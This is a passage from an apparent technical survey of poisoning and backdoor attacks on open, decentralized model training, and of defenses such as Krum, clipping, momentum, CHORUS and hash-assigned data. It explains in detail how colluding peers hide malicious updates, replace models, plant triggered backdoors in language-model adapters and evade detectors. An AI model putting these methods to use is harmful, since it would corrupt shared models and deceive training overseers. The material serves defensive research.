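The table lookup is correct, but the fraction appears to be wrong. Only the 26 honest values are scattered at random, so for the colluders to expect two of them beyond the threshold, 24/26 = 0.923 of them must fall below it. That gives z = 1.43. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, also thought the formula should count only the honest peers. At z = 1.75, the colluders can expect about one honest value beyond their own. The chance of at least two is only about 28 percent, compared with about 60 percent at z = 1.43.

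The error makes little difference to the median. If 24 of 50 peers collude and submit enormous numbers, the median still lands halfway between the two largest honest values, which on average is about 1.76σ above the mean. A small shift is useful because the same vector can also get past a length check and Krum.

A rough calculation shows why Krum is vulnerable. Let σ be the standard deviation of each weight across honest updates, and let D² be the sum of σ² over all the weights. Two honest updates are then a squared distance of about 2D² apart. A colluder who shifts every weight by one standard deviation from the honest mean is also about 2D² from each honest peer. With 10 colluders among 50 peers, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbors, then selects the update with the lowest score. An honest peer scores about 38 × 2D² = 76D². A colluder scores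 only about 29 × 2D² = 58D², because nine of its neighbors are identical colluders at distance zero, so Krum selects it. By this arithmetic the advantage should disappear once the shift exceeds about 1.3σ. But in an experiment on handwritten digits, Krum still selected the malicious vector at 1.5σ, so real updates evidently don't scatter as evenly as the calculation assumes.

The attackers can estimate μ and σ without seeing anyone else's updates, by computing honest updates on their own machines. This works as long as everyone's data comes from the same source, as it usually does in open runs.

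Baruch and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 51 machines. In the disruption experiment, a fifth of the machines shifted every weight by one standard deviation. In the backdoor experiment, 12 machines tried to make the model assign any image with a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in its upper left corner to one class. They trained a copy of the model on such images, with a penalty for deviating from the honest machines' average, and then limited the change in each weight to 0.2 standard deviations.

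| Rule | Accuracy lost to disruption | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Bulyan uses Krum to choose a set of candidates and then takes their trimmed mean. The model reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack, so the losses in the first column must be shares of that figure, not percentage points. Under Krum, accuracy would have fallen to about 20 percent, twice the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Even when only 5 percent of the machines were malicious, the model trained with Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

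Plain averaging did best on every measure because it dilutes a small shift. If a fifth of the machines shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Organizers can't rely on plain averaging, however, because a single oversized update would ruin the run. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know which aggregation rule is in use could have one machine send oversized updates while the others use the small shift.

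The backdoor worked against all three robust rules, since none of them checks how an update changes the model's behavior. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, too much to meet the strict definition of a backdoor. Some of that drop may come from the rules themselves, but Baruch and colleagues give no figures for the rules without an attack. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was at least 99.9 percent under all three rules, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Under plain averaging the success rate was only 36.9 percent, but it rose to 100 percent when the attackers let their updates differ from the mean by up to a full standard deviation and gave the backdoor more weight in training.

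### Why a rule needs memory

A value one standard deviation above the mean is unremarkable in a single round. If a peer submits such a value 100 times in a row, it is almost certainly cheating, because the average of 100 honest values would usually lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum cannot use this evidence because they process each round separately.

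Karimireddy and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. It covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the peers' names in each round. For any such method there is a simple, bowl-shaped problem on which the expected loss remains above the minimum by at least the order of

δσ²/λ

however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and λ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The attackers can do the most damage on flat problems, where the honest gradient is weak and a small steady push carries the model a long way.

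Their remedy is to have each peer submit a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

An honest peer's noise varies from step to step and mostly cancels out in the running average, but a constant push does not. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of an honest peer's submission falls to about 0.23σ. A colluder who pushes by 1.75σ at every step is therefore more than seven standard deviations from the mean and easy to spot.

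Colluders who know about the momentum can reduce their push to 1.75 × 0.23σ, or about 0.4σ, and stay as well hidden as before. The defense thus reduces the harm without exposing the attackers. With β = 0.99 they must stay within about 0.12σ, but the model also responds more slowly to new gradients. In the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, β gets closer to 1 as the planned run gets longer, so the largest push that can stay hidden shrinks toward zero.

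The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, of which 11 were malicious in the inner product manipulation attack and 5 in the others. Without momentum, the "A Little Is Enough" attack significantly reduced accuracy under every aggregation rule, including centered clipping. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

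Memory only helps if each name stays attached to the same peer. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different peers can be malicious in each round, their impossibility result applies to every method, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues drew a new random set of attackers at every step, so memory could not have guaranteed success in their experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which an open run by definition does only loosely. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor machine joined about twice on average. A peer that returns under a new name starts with a clean history, and an honest newcomer has no running average to submit yet.

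### How much harm to expect

These experiments favored the attackers. Xie and colleagues let them control 44 or 48 percent of the workers and see every honest gradient. Baruch and colleagues needed fewer machines and less knowledge. However, the NeurIPS reviewer who commented on their formula also objected that three models on small datasets were far from enough to validate an attack. Another reviewer argued that the attack succeeds only because honest updates vary so much, and that the paper should have examined this more closely. The results support this argument. Shifting every machine's weights by half a standard deviation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6 to 28.4 percent, but on the easier digits only from 96.1 to 89.0 percent, because the machines' updates varied less there.

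*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) evaluates poisoning attacks on federated learning as companies run it, and argues that realistic attackers do less harm than the early papers implied. Part of this argument applies to open runs, where few saboteurs control a quarter of the participants and large batches reduce the noise in honest updates, making malicious ones harder to hide.

Open runs are more exposed because they are small. A single phone among millions has almost no influence on a federated model, but Covenant-72B combined an average of only 16.9 updates per round, so each peer contributed about 6 percent of the result. One malicious peer would exceed the share at which a model trained with Krum lost a third of its accuracy in Baruch and colleagues' experiment. However, Covenant-72B used a plain average of rescaled updates, and plain averaging withstood small shifts best. Rescaling also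 limits the oversized updates that make plain averaging dangerous, so the combination may defend against disruption better than its simplicity suggests.

There is little evidence from language models. The most relevant recent work is the SENTINEL detector of Dolatabadi and colleagues, who trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 machines. It applies to training in stages, where a median can't be used because machines pass signals on to the next stage instead of averaging them. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep a running average of normal signals and flag machines whose signals deviate too far from it. They remove a machine after five violations, or after one that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold, and erase one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. The detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed attackers and false alarms, was above 90 percent.

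Besides trusted verifiers, the method needs honest machines for the first and last stages, an initial period with no attackers, and an honest majority in every stage. Pluralis already runs the first and last stages of its own model and could presumably supply the machines for the other stages at the start of a run.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested a modified version of the attack from "A Little Is Enough". Their attacker adds random noise of about the permitted size, while Baruch and colleagues' original pushes every weight steadily in one direction. Random noise largely cancels out over many steps instead of accumulating as a steady push does. Detecting or surviving the noisy version is therefore weak evidence that a language model would withstand the original attack.

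## Backdoors planted through submitted updates

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor can let the rest of the training proceed normally. They train a copy of the shared model on ordinary data mixed with examples containing the backdoor's trigger, then submit an update that pulls the shared model toward this copy. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how well this works when the organizers use defenses. Much of the disagreement is about whether honest participants' data contain anything that would correct the backdoor.

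### Replacing the model in a single round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that one participant can swap the entire shared model for another. Let θ be the shared weights and θ_b the attacker's backdoored copy. If the group averages n updates and applies a step size α, the attacker can work out which update makes the next shared model exactly θ_b:

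Δ_attacker = (n/α) · (θ − θ_b) − (the sum of the other updates)

This is the trick from the earlier three-peer example, with a backdoored model as the target. The attacker can't see the other updates in advance, but late in training this hardly matters. By then the model has learned what the participants' data have in common, so what remains in each update is mostly peculiar to one participant. These remainders roughly cancel out when added, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero and multiply its own update by n/α. Early in training, the participants' updates still reflect common patterns, so their sum is large and moves the result away from the attacker's target. Later rounds also overwrite the weights that hold a backdoor planted this early.

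Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two models. One classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had 100 participants, ten of them in each round. The other predicted the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, 100 of them in each round. The image model moved only a tenth of the way toward the average of its ten updates, while the text model moved all the way to the average of its 100, so the multiplier was 100 in both cases.

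The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. The attacker also wanted the word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Such backdoors work on unmodified inputs, so ordinary users can trigger them without knowing.

After one malicious update, the attack success rate was almost 100 percent, and accuracy on the main task did not change. An attacker who trained on the same poisoned data but didn't multiply the update had no success in a single round. A single update could also carry ten different backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90 percent.

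When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1 percent of the participants in the image task worked as well as ordinary data poisoning by 20 percent. In the text task, 8 attackers among the 80,000 participants were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent. Ordinary poisoning needed far more attackers, but the paper gives two different figures, 400 and 2.5 percent of participants, which is about 2,000.

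An update multiplied by 100 is easy to recognize by its length. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but unrealistic, and expects attackers to submit smaller backdoored updates over several rounds instead. In Covenant-72B, rescaling would have canceled the multiplication, so one attacker among 17 selected peers would have moved the model only about a seventeenth of the way toward the backdoored copy.

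### Length limits and noise

A length limit hinders the attacker less when the trigger is rare and the desired output is common, because the weights don't have to move as far. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this for several sentences, using a multiplier of 80. Teaching the model to end "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes", which appears almost 800 times less often in the Reddit posts, halved the length to 26.7. Using the rare word "palatable" instead of "delicious" raised it to 89.5.

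If the organizers shortened every update to a length of 15, a lone attacker would need about four rounds for the first sentence and two for the one with "tastes", assuming honest training undid none of the attacker's progress between rounds. Several colluders could also divide the update among themselves and finish in one round. In one test, five colluders among 100 participants submitted updates of normal length and still reached a 50 percent success rate.

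An attacker who knows what the organizers check can also train the backdoored copy to pass. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by minimizing

λ · (error on ordinary and triggered examples) + (1 − λ) · (abnormality)

where abnormality is whatever the organizers measure, such as the distance from the shared model, and λ sets the balance.

Researchers have also tested a defense borrowed from privacy research, which shortens long updates and then adds random noise to the average. With 1,000 participants per round, the backdoor still worked if at least 5 percent were attackers. Limits strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

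Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. In their experiment with handwritten digits, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 therefore affected few honest participants, while a single attacker among 30 could move the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. The attacker knew the limit, trained within it and took part in every round. The limit of 3 nevertheless suppressed the backdoor at almost no cost to accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise to the average made it considerably more effective. (Anyone who wants to copy this defense should note that the paper calls the noise level of 0.025 a variance in the text and a standard deviation in a caption, which differ by a factor of six.)

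Noise probably works against backdoors because it disrupts every small adjustment to the weights. Many honest participants then repair the damage to the main task, while only the attacker repairs the damage to the backdoor.

Correctly labeled sevens from honest participants helped the defense. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors covering more writers were harder to plant. They warned that attackers might find better ways to use limited updates over many rounds.

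### Triggers nobody else trains on

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded by choosing inputs that almost never appear in honest participants' data, so honest training includes almost no examples that would correct the backdoor. They call a set of examples a p-edge-case set if each input x has probability P(x) ≤ p under the ordinary data, for some small p > 0.

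For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the researchers downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset lacks, and labeled them as trucks. For a digit classifier, they took sevens from old Swedish church records, written in an unfamiliar style, and labeled them as ones. For a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, they collected positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labeled them negative.

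The weaker attacker changes only its own training data. The stronger one also changes the training procedure, moving the weights back to within a fixed distance of the shared model every few steps so that the finished update is small enough to pass the organizers' checks. One attacker took part in every tenth round, with ten participants per round, so only one update in a hundred was malicious.

| Defense | Attacker who changes only the data | Attacker who also controls training |
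|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| Geometric median | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| MultiKrum | Fails on images, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. To get past both the geometric median and Krum, the stronger attacker had to stay closer to the shared model than the length limit required. Krum then made the attack easier, because it adopts one update without averaging it with the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same in a round with 1,000 participants. When a tiny fraction of them were attackers who all submitted a backdoored model close to the shared one, Krum had a high chance of selecting it.

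A carefully tuned attack also succeeded despite a small amount of noise. More noise could stop the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy, especially on correctly labeled Southwest planes. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labeled Southwest photographs, Krum never selected any of their updates. A defense that rejects unusual updates can't easily distinguish false information about a rare subject from accurate information.

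The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. As Sun and colleagues would have predicted, Wang and colleagues' attack weakened when honest participants held 90 percent of the rare examples with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong with an even split. This favors attackers in open runs, because they can make up a trigger that appears nowhere in the corpus. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor than narrow ones, and the largest networks in either paper were far smaller than a language model.

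### Hardness results for defenders

Wang and colleagues also proved that backdoors are hard to rule out in general. Their main theorem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. If such alterations exist for a given network, then a backdoored version of the network exists nearby. For one layer with weights W, the backdoored weights W′ satisfy

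‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

Here ε is the size of the alterations and m is the number of inputs in the backdoor. The number ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's inputs for every example, and it is small when some examples give the layer nearly the same inputs.

The proof constructs W′ directly. The new layer must produce the same output as before on ordinary inputs, and on each backdoor input it must produce what the old layer would have produced for the altered version. The later layers don't change, so they make the same mistake they would make on the altered input.

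These requirements form a system of linear equations. The construction needs at least as many units in the layer as there are examples. Language models have thousands of units per layer and billions of training sequences, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But an attacker doesn't need an exact match on every ordinary input, so a backdoor may still be possible in these models.

Checking whether a network agrees with a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for all networks would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This describes the worst case, and some backdoors may be easy to find. Organizers face a harder task in one respect, because they have no function that gives the correct output for every possible text.

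The last result is that a backdoor can occupy such a small region of inputs that methods following gradients will almost certainly miss it. The published proof sketch appears to contain an error. It hides the backdoor among inputs whose n entries, each between 0 and 1, average at least one half, but half of all uniformly random inputs meet that condition. Raising the threshold to three quarters repairs the argument, because at most e^(−n/8) of inputs then qualify, or about four in a million for n = 100. Outside that region, the backdoored function and the correct one are identical and flat, so no gradient points toward the difference.

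### Why a convergence theorem gives no protection

An organizer might hope that the theorems behind robust aggregation also exclude backdoors. They don't, for reasons that are easiest to check one at a time:

1. A convergence theorem is about the clean loss L. It guarantees that training brings L close to its minimum, or that training reaches weights where the slope of L is small.
2. L is an average over the honest data, so the model's response to a trigger that never occurs there has no effect on it.
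3. Large networks have enough spare capacity to learn a response to the trigger while barely changing their other behavior. There are therefore weights with a backdoor and weights without one that have almost the same L and the same slope.
4. The theorem is true if training ends at either set of weights, so it can't exclude the backdoored one.

Only the third step depends on experiments. Those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues support it, since their backdoors had high success rates and left accuracy almost unchanged. *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by treating the backdoor as a side task that the model learns alongside the main one. A guarantee that the model will learn the main task doesn't prevent it from also learning the backdoor.

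Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, its clean loss is u², and a backdoor works once v exceeds 1. Honest gradients reduce u but don't change v. If a clipping rule lets an attacker push v by 0.001 per round, the backdoor works after about 1,000 rounds, while u still approaches zero as the theorem guarantees. The median would block this attack, because every honest update to v is zero. In a real network, honest updates scatter around zero, so an attacker can hide small malicious updates among them, as the backdoor in "A Little Is Enough" did.

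The argument doesn't hold if the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and training reaches that minimum, because the finished model is then the one honest training would have produced. Neural networks don't have such a loss. Even the more complete guarantees that Karimireddy and colleagues call for, which cover the whole training process instead of one aggregation step, concern only the loss on ordinary data.

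A limit on how far attackers can move the aggregate in each round is more relevant. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) offers a strong limit with a practical amount of computation, and its method nullified many existing poisoning attacks in experiments. In the example with two weights, such a limit determines how many rounds the attacker needs. To rule out a backdoor, the organizers would have to show that the limit multiplied by the number of rounds is smaller than the distance the weights must move to create it. They can't know that distance without knowing the backdoor.

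### Whether public data leave the attacker any room

Most of these experiments simulate federated learning, where participants' data differ. An open run uses public data and large batches, which make honest updates more alike, so a poisoned update should be easier to spot.

The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues relies on honest participants' updates looking unusual. In one of their tests, 28 of 100 honest participants submitted, at least once, an image model no better than random guessing, because their own photographs were so unbalanced. Organizers who rejected every poor update would have lost much of the honest work. In an open run, an update that bad would be a reason for suspicion. Combining updates by their median would probably also reduce accuracy less in an open run. It lowered the accuracy of the Reddit word predictor from 19.3 to 16.2 percent with no attackers present, which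 Bagdasaryan and colleagues blame partly on the diversity of the users.

Wang and colleagues ran one test in which 90 participants had identically distributed data. The backdoor got in without Krum, but Krum kept it out even though the attacker submitted updates for 50 rounds in a row. This is little evidence that identically distributed data helps, because the attacker changed only its data, and Krum had also stopped that kind of attacker when participants' data differed.

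*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) proposes reversing the change to any weight when too few participants agree on its direction. In a test with identically distributed data, this protected the model significantly better than plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median and two other rules, so similar data had not been enough to protect the model under those rules. The method also slowed training.

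Large batches help less than one might expect. Suppose an update averages the gradients of B text sequences, and a single sequence's gradient typically lies a distance s from the mean. An honest update then misses the true mean by about s/√B. An attacker replaces k of the sequences with triggered ones, whose gradients all point the same way and also have a length of about s. This shifts the update by k · s/B, which is no longer than the honest error as long as

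k ≤ √B

An attacker can poison at most about 76 of the 5,760 sequences in a Covenant-72B update, or 1.3 percent. In a larger batch, an attacker can poison more sequences, but they make up a smaller share of the batch.

The run lasted about 5,500 rounds, judging by its 1.1 trillion tokens and average of 16.9 updates per round. Souly and others found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If each document fits into one sequence, an attacker could supply all 250 by poisoning one sequence every 22 rounds. Each poisoned sequence would shift the attacker's update by about 1/76 of the update's ordinary noise.

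This estimate is rough because it treats 30 local steps as one gradient and uses a number from experiments with poisoned corpora, not poisoned updates. A rule with memory could also still detect an attacker who stays within the noise, although poisoning one sequence in 22 rounds leaves it very little to compare.

Public data and large batches therefore make sudden attacks conspicuous but do little against patient ones.

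### One attacker among sixteen nodes

There is still little evidence from modern language models. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning "underexplored". *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 nodes that fine-tuned a model together without a central server. Each node trained an adapter on private data, exchanged only that adapter with three neighbors, and averaged the adapters it received with its own. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, about 80 megabytes in this study, that modifies a frozen base model.

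The one malicious node inserted the word "BadMagic" into 600 of its training instructions and replaced their answers with a refusal. It ignored the adapters that other nodes sent, so averaging did not weaken its backdoor. It did not need to scale up its adapter, which made up a quarter of each neighbor's average, a far larger share than a peer had in Covenant-72B.

In a test with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Alpaca instruction dataset, the backdoor's success rate on the worst-affected honest node stayed near the normal refusal rate of 5 percent for the first 12 of 24 rounds. Even an organizer who knew the trigger would have found almost nothing at that point. The rate then rose steeply, reaching 78 percent by the end, averaged over three runs. Honest nodes that had picked up some of the backdoor passed it on to their own neighbors.

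The backdoor barely changed the loss on clean data, so monitoring that loss would not have exposed it. The loss ended at 1.236 when the backdoor spread freely and at 1.239 when every neighbor rejected the attacker's adapters. Across two models and two datasets, the loss with the backdoor ranged from 0.011 lower to 0.007 higher than without it.

Biswas and colleagues then tested a defense called CHORUS, in which each node checks each adapter it receives by prompting it. The node shows the adapter three sample exchanges, one of which pairs an instruction containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. It then gives the adapter a harmless instruction with the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. If an adapter refuses on more than a quarter of 30 such prompts, the node votes against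 it, and all the nodes that received the adapter decide by majority.

A separate test searches for the sentence that the attacker's model has memorized. The node replaces the sample refusal with a helpful answer and collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing anyway. For each phrase y, it measures how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce y after seeing it in an example:

M(y) = average of [ log P(y, with the example) − log P(y, without it) ] per token

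A clean model learns from the example, so M is large. A model that has memorized y was already likely to produce it, so M is close to zero. The node computes M for its own adapter as well and rejects the sender if

M_sender(y) / M_own(y) < 0.1

For the attacker's refusal, a receiving node's own value was about 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08. Across all the phrases tested in one set of runs, the ratio was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest nodes. The threshold of 0.1 therefore separates the two groups, but it is close to the lowest honest ratio.

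The table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, an earlier method that looks for adapters whose weights point in unusual directions, and with an ideal defense that is given the attacker's identity. Each range covers the two models and two datasets.

| | No defense | AlignIns | CHORUS | Ideal defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate on the attacker's neighbors | 48–63% | 0.2–23% | 0–2.2% | 0–1.7% |
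| Malicious adapters rejected | None | 75–97% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest adapters rejected | None | 34–37% | 0.1–4.7% | None |

In the main setting, each test alone caught about nine in ten malicious adapters, and together they caught all of them. The refusal test works from the start but weakens as the attacker's model memorizes its refusal, while the phrase test needs a few rounds to collect material. CHORUS withstood an attacker who trained specifically to pass the refusal test. The attacker passed that test by round 15, but the phrase test still rejected the adapter. Biswas and colleagues did not report results for an attacker who trained against both tests. The main drawback of CHORUS is that runs took three to four times as long.

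These results are strong for the attack CHORUS targets, a fixed refusal. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty code, or obey requests it should refuse, produces no refusal to copy and perhaps no fixed phrase to find. CHORUS also assumes that most of each node's neighbors are honest.

The attacker in this study sends out a model that already contains the whole backdoor, so prompting the model can reveal it. In an open run, a patient attacker could instead start every round from the shared weights and move them only slightly toward the backdoor. No single update would then behave suspiciously, and the shared model would behave suspiciously only once the small changes had added up to a working backdoor.

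The method also requires prompting a complete model, which contributors to Pluralis-8B never have. An attacker can plant a backdoor without one. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, a peer that held only one of four stages of a small Llama model made the model answer 94 percent of unsafe prompts containing the trigger.

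## Assigning each volunteer's training data by hash

Someone planting a backdoor through updates needs to train on text that contains the trigger. A run with a public corpus can try to prevent this by using a hash function to assign each peer's training examples. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, but the only known way to find an input that gives a chosen string is trial and error.

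### From a public corpus to one peer's batch

The peers first have to agree on what the corpus contains. They can do this with a Merkle tree, built by hashing every document and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, changing any document changes the root, and proving that a document belongs to a corpus of n documents takes only about log₂ n hashes. Covenant-72B's main training phase used 1.09 trillion tokens, or about 532 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. A proof for one sequence would need 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte. Covenant-72B's organizers used a simpler method, converting the text to tokens in advance and hosting the files themselves so that peers and validators worked from the same copies.

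Next, the peers need a random number that none of them can steer. Gorbunov and colleagues generate one with a protocol based on Manuel Blum's 1983 method for flipping a coin by telephone:

1. Each peer i picks a random string xᵢ and a second, long random string sᵢ.
2. The peer broadcasts the hash of i, xᵢ and sᵢ together, which commits it to xᵢ without revealing it.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and check everyone else's against the hashes.
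4. They combine the xᵢ into a number r with the "exclusive or" operation: a bit of r is 1 if an odd number of peers have a 1 in that position.

If three peers picked 1011, 0110 and 1100, r would be 0001. A single honest peer is enough to make r random, because the others must commit before they see its string. The long string sᵢ stops an attacker from hashing every possible xᵢ in advance and looking up which one matches a commitment. Including i in the hash stops a peer from copying another's commitment, which would make their two strings cancel out.

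The last peer to reveal its string learns r before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal the string and force a new draw. Gorbunov and colleagues propose banning any peer that does this and starting again. They say this eliminates the bias, but attackers can still force redraws by giving up an identity each time. Attackers with ten identities could see up to ten draws, but would have only one identity left to exploit the last.

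Some systems get their randomness elsewhere. In the network behind Psyche Consilience, a program on a blockchain supplies the random seed, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for running models on strangers' machines, assigns roles with a verifiable random function, whose output comes with a proof that it was computed correctly.

With r in hand, the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues sets peer i's seed for the next step to

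seedᵢ = hash(r, i)

The peer feeds this seed to an ordinary random number generator, which picks the examples in its batch. Anyone who knows r and i can pick out the same examples. The group also uses r to choose whose work to check, so it draws r only after every peer has published a hash of its gradient for the current step.

### Why the choice and order of genuine text matter

A Merkle proof shows that a peer trained on text from the corpus, but the peer may still have chosen which text. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can do considerable harm with only genuine examples, by choosing the order in which the model sees them.

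Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and a step size of 0.5. Batch A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2 and batch B has the loss (θ + 1)²/2. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B and then A moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The two batches have equal and opposite gradients at the starting weight, but the later batch has more influence because its gradient is computed after the first batch has moved the weight.

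For a pass through N batches with a small step size η, the general formula is

θ_end ≈ θ − η · Σⱼ gⱼ + η² · Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼgₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The attacker manipulates the second sum, which depends on the batches that came earlier.

Shumailov and colleagues tested attackers who couldn't see the model. The attacker trained a small substitute model on the same data, ranked the examples by the substitute's loss, and fed them to the real model in an order based on the ranking. In one version the attacker only reordered whole batches, and in another the attacker also regrouped the examples into new batches. The table gives the best test accuracy for classifiers of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and news articles (AG News), with ranges covering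 four ordering strategies.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples regrouped | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The image models trained on regrouped examples reached these scores in the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still only watching. Afterwards they did little better than random guessing. In another experiment, the attacker manipulated only the tenth pass, and the image model was still 3 percent less accurate at the hundredth. But reordering whole batches had no effect on the news classifier, so the results for images may overstate the danger to language models.

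The attacker can also plant a backdoor without any triggered examples in the training data, by computing the gradient that a triggered batch would produce and then searching the genuine data for a batch with a similar gradient. In the experiments, the attacker sampled 300 random batches and used the closest match, and three to five such batches were usually enough. With batches of 32 images and access to the model's weights, the attack succeeded 91 percent of the time when the trigger was a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image, compared with over 99 percent for ordinary poisoning. The rate fell to 69 percent with batches of 128 images. With a trigger made of nine white lines, it never exceeded 34 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance.

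Peers in data-parallel training hold the full weights, so they could use the stronger version of this attack. However, the attacker in these experiments controlled all the data the model saw, while a peer in Covenant-72B controlled about a seventeenth. The attack also succeeded less often with larger batches, which suggests it would be harder in Covenant-72B, where each update used thousands of sequences.

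Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. The hash rule lets them do this for both the choice of examples and their order. Order doesn't affect a single gradient, because the gradient is an average over its examples, but a peer that takes 30 local steps before submitting its update could otherwise manipulate the order of the data across those steps.

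### What a tenth of the peers can achieve

Suppose 2 of the 20 peers in each round of Covenant-72B are malicious. Together, the 20 peers train on 115,200 sequences per round. If peers choose their own data, the attackers can fill a tenth of these, or 11,520 sequences, with triggered text each round. That is 46 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and others. Updates this heavily poisoned might stand out, but the attackers could spread the poison over many rounds.

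If the attackers have to train on what the hash assigns them, every sequence they receive is a random draw from the corpus. They should therefore expect the same proportion of poisoned data as in the whole corpus, which is zero if the corpus is clean. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, attackers who process a tenth of the data will receive about 25 in one pass, and honest peers will receive the rest. The attackers therefore gain nothing by joining the run, and would do better to poison the corpus from outside.

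### Checking that peers used their data

A peer can still download its assigned text and train on something else, so somebody has to check whether it did the training it was assigned. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes the same limit in its own records, where hashes show that nobody has altered the records but not that the training behind them was correct.

A validator can easily check that volunteers used their assigned data when their submissions contain it. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a reinforcement learning run, volunteers submit answers that their copies of the model wrote to assigned prompts, so a validator can compare each prompt with the one it assigned. The same comparison doesn't work for a gradient, which doesn't reveal the text that produced it.

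The strictest check is to recompute the gradient and compare its hash with the one the peer published, as validators do in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, replacing even one sequence changes the hash. But recomputing the gradient takes as much computation as the original work, and identical chips can produce slightly different results. Nous Research says that finding a practical way to implement verification is an open problem.

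The alternative is a statistical test of whether an update looks as though its sender trained on the assigned data. Lidin and colleagues built such a test into Gauntlet, the scoring system they introduced with Templar-1B and later used for Covenant-72B. Another reason they didn't require exact recomputation was that they wanted peers to improve on the standard procedure. A peer in Templar-1B had to train on its assigned data, but could also use more data or tune its settings.

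### How Gauntlet works

A Gauntlet validator first measures how much an update Δ from one peer reduces the loss on a sample of data D:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

A positive score means the update helps. The test step β is smaller than the real training step because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and a large step could make a good update look harmful.

These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer whose behavior doesn't change, but the ranking of peers within a round is more consistent. The validators in Templar-1B therefore scored five randomly chosen peers per round on random data, ranked them, and fed the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to get each peer's loss rating.

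For the same peers, the validator also compares the scores on assigned and random data, and updates a running average μ:

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

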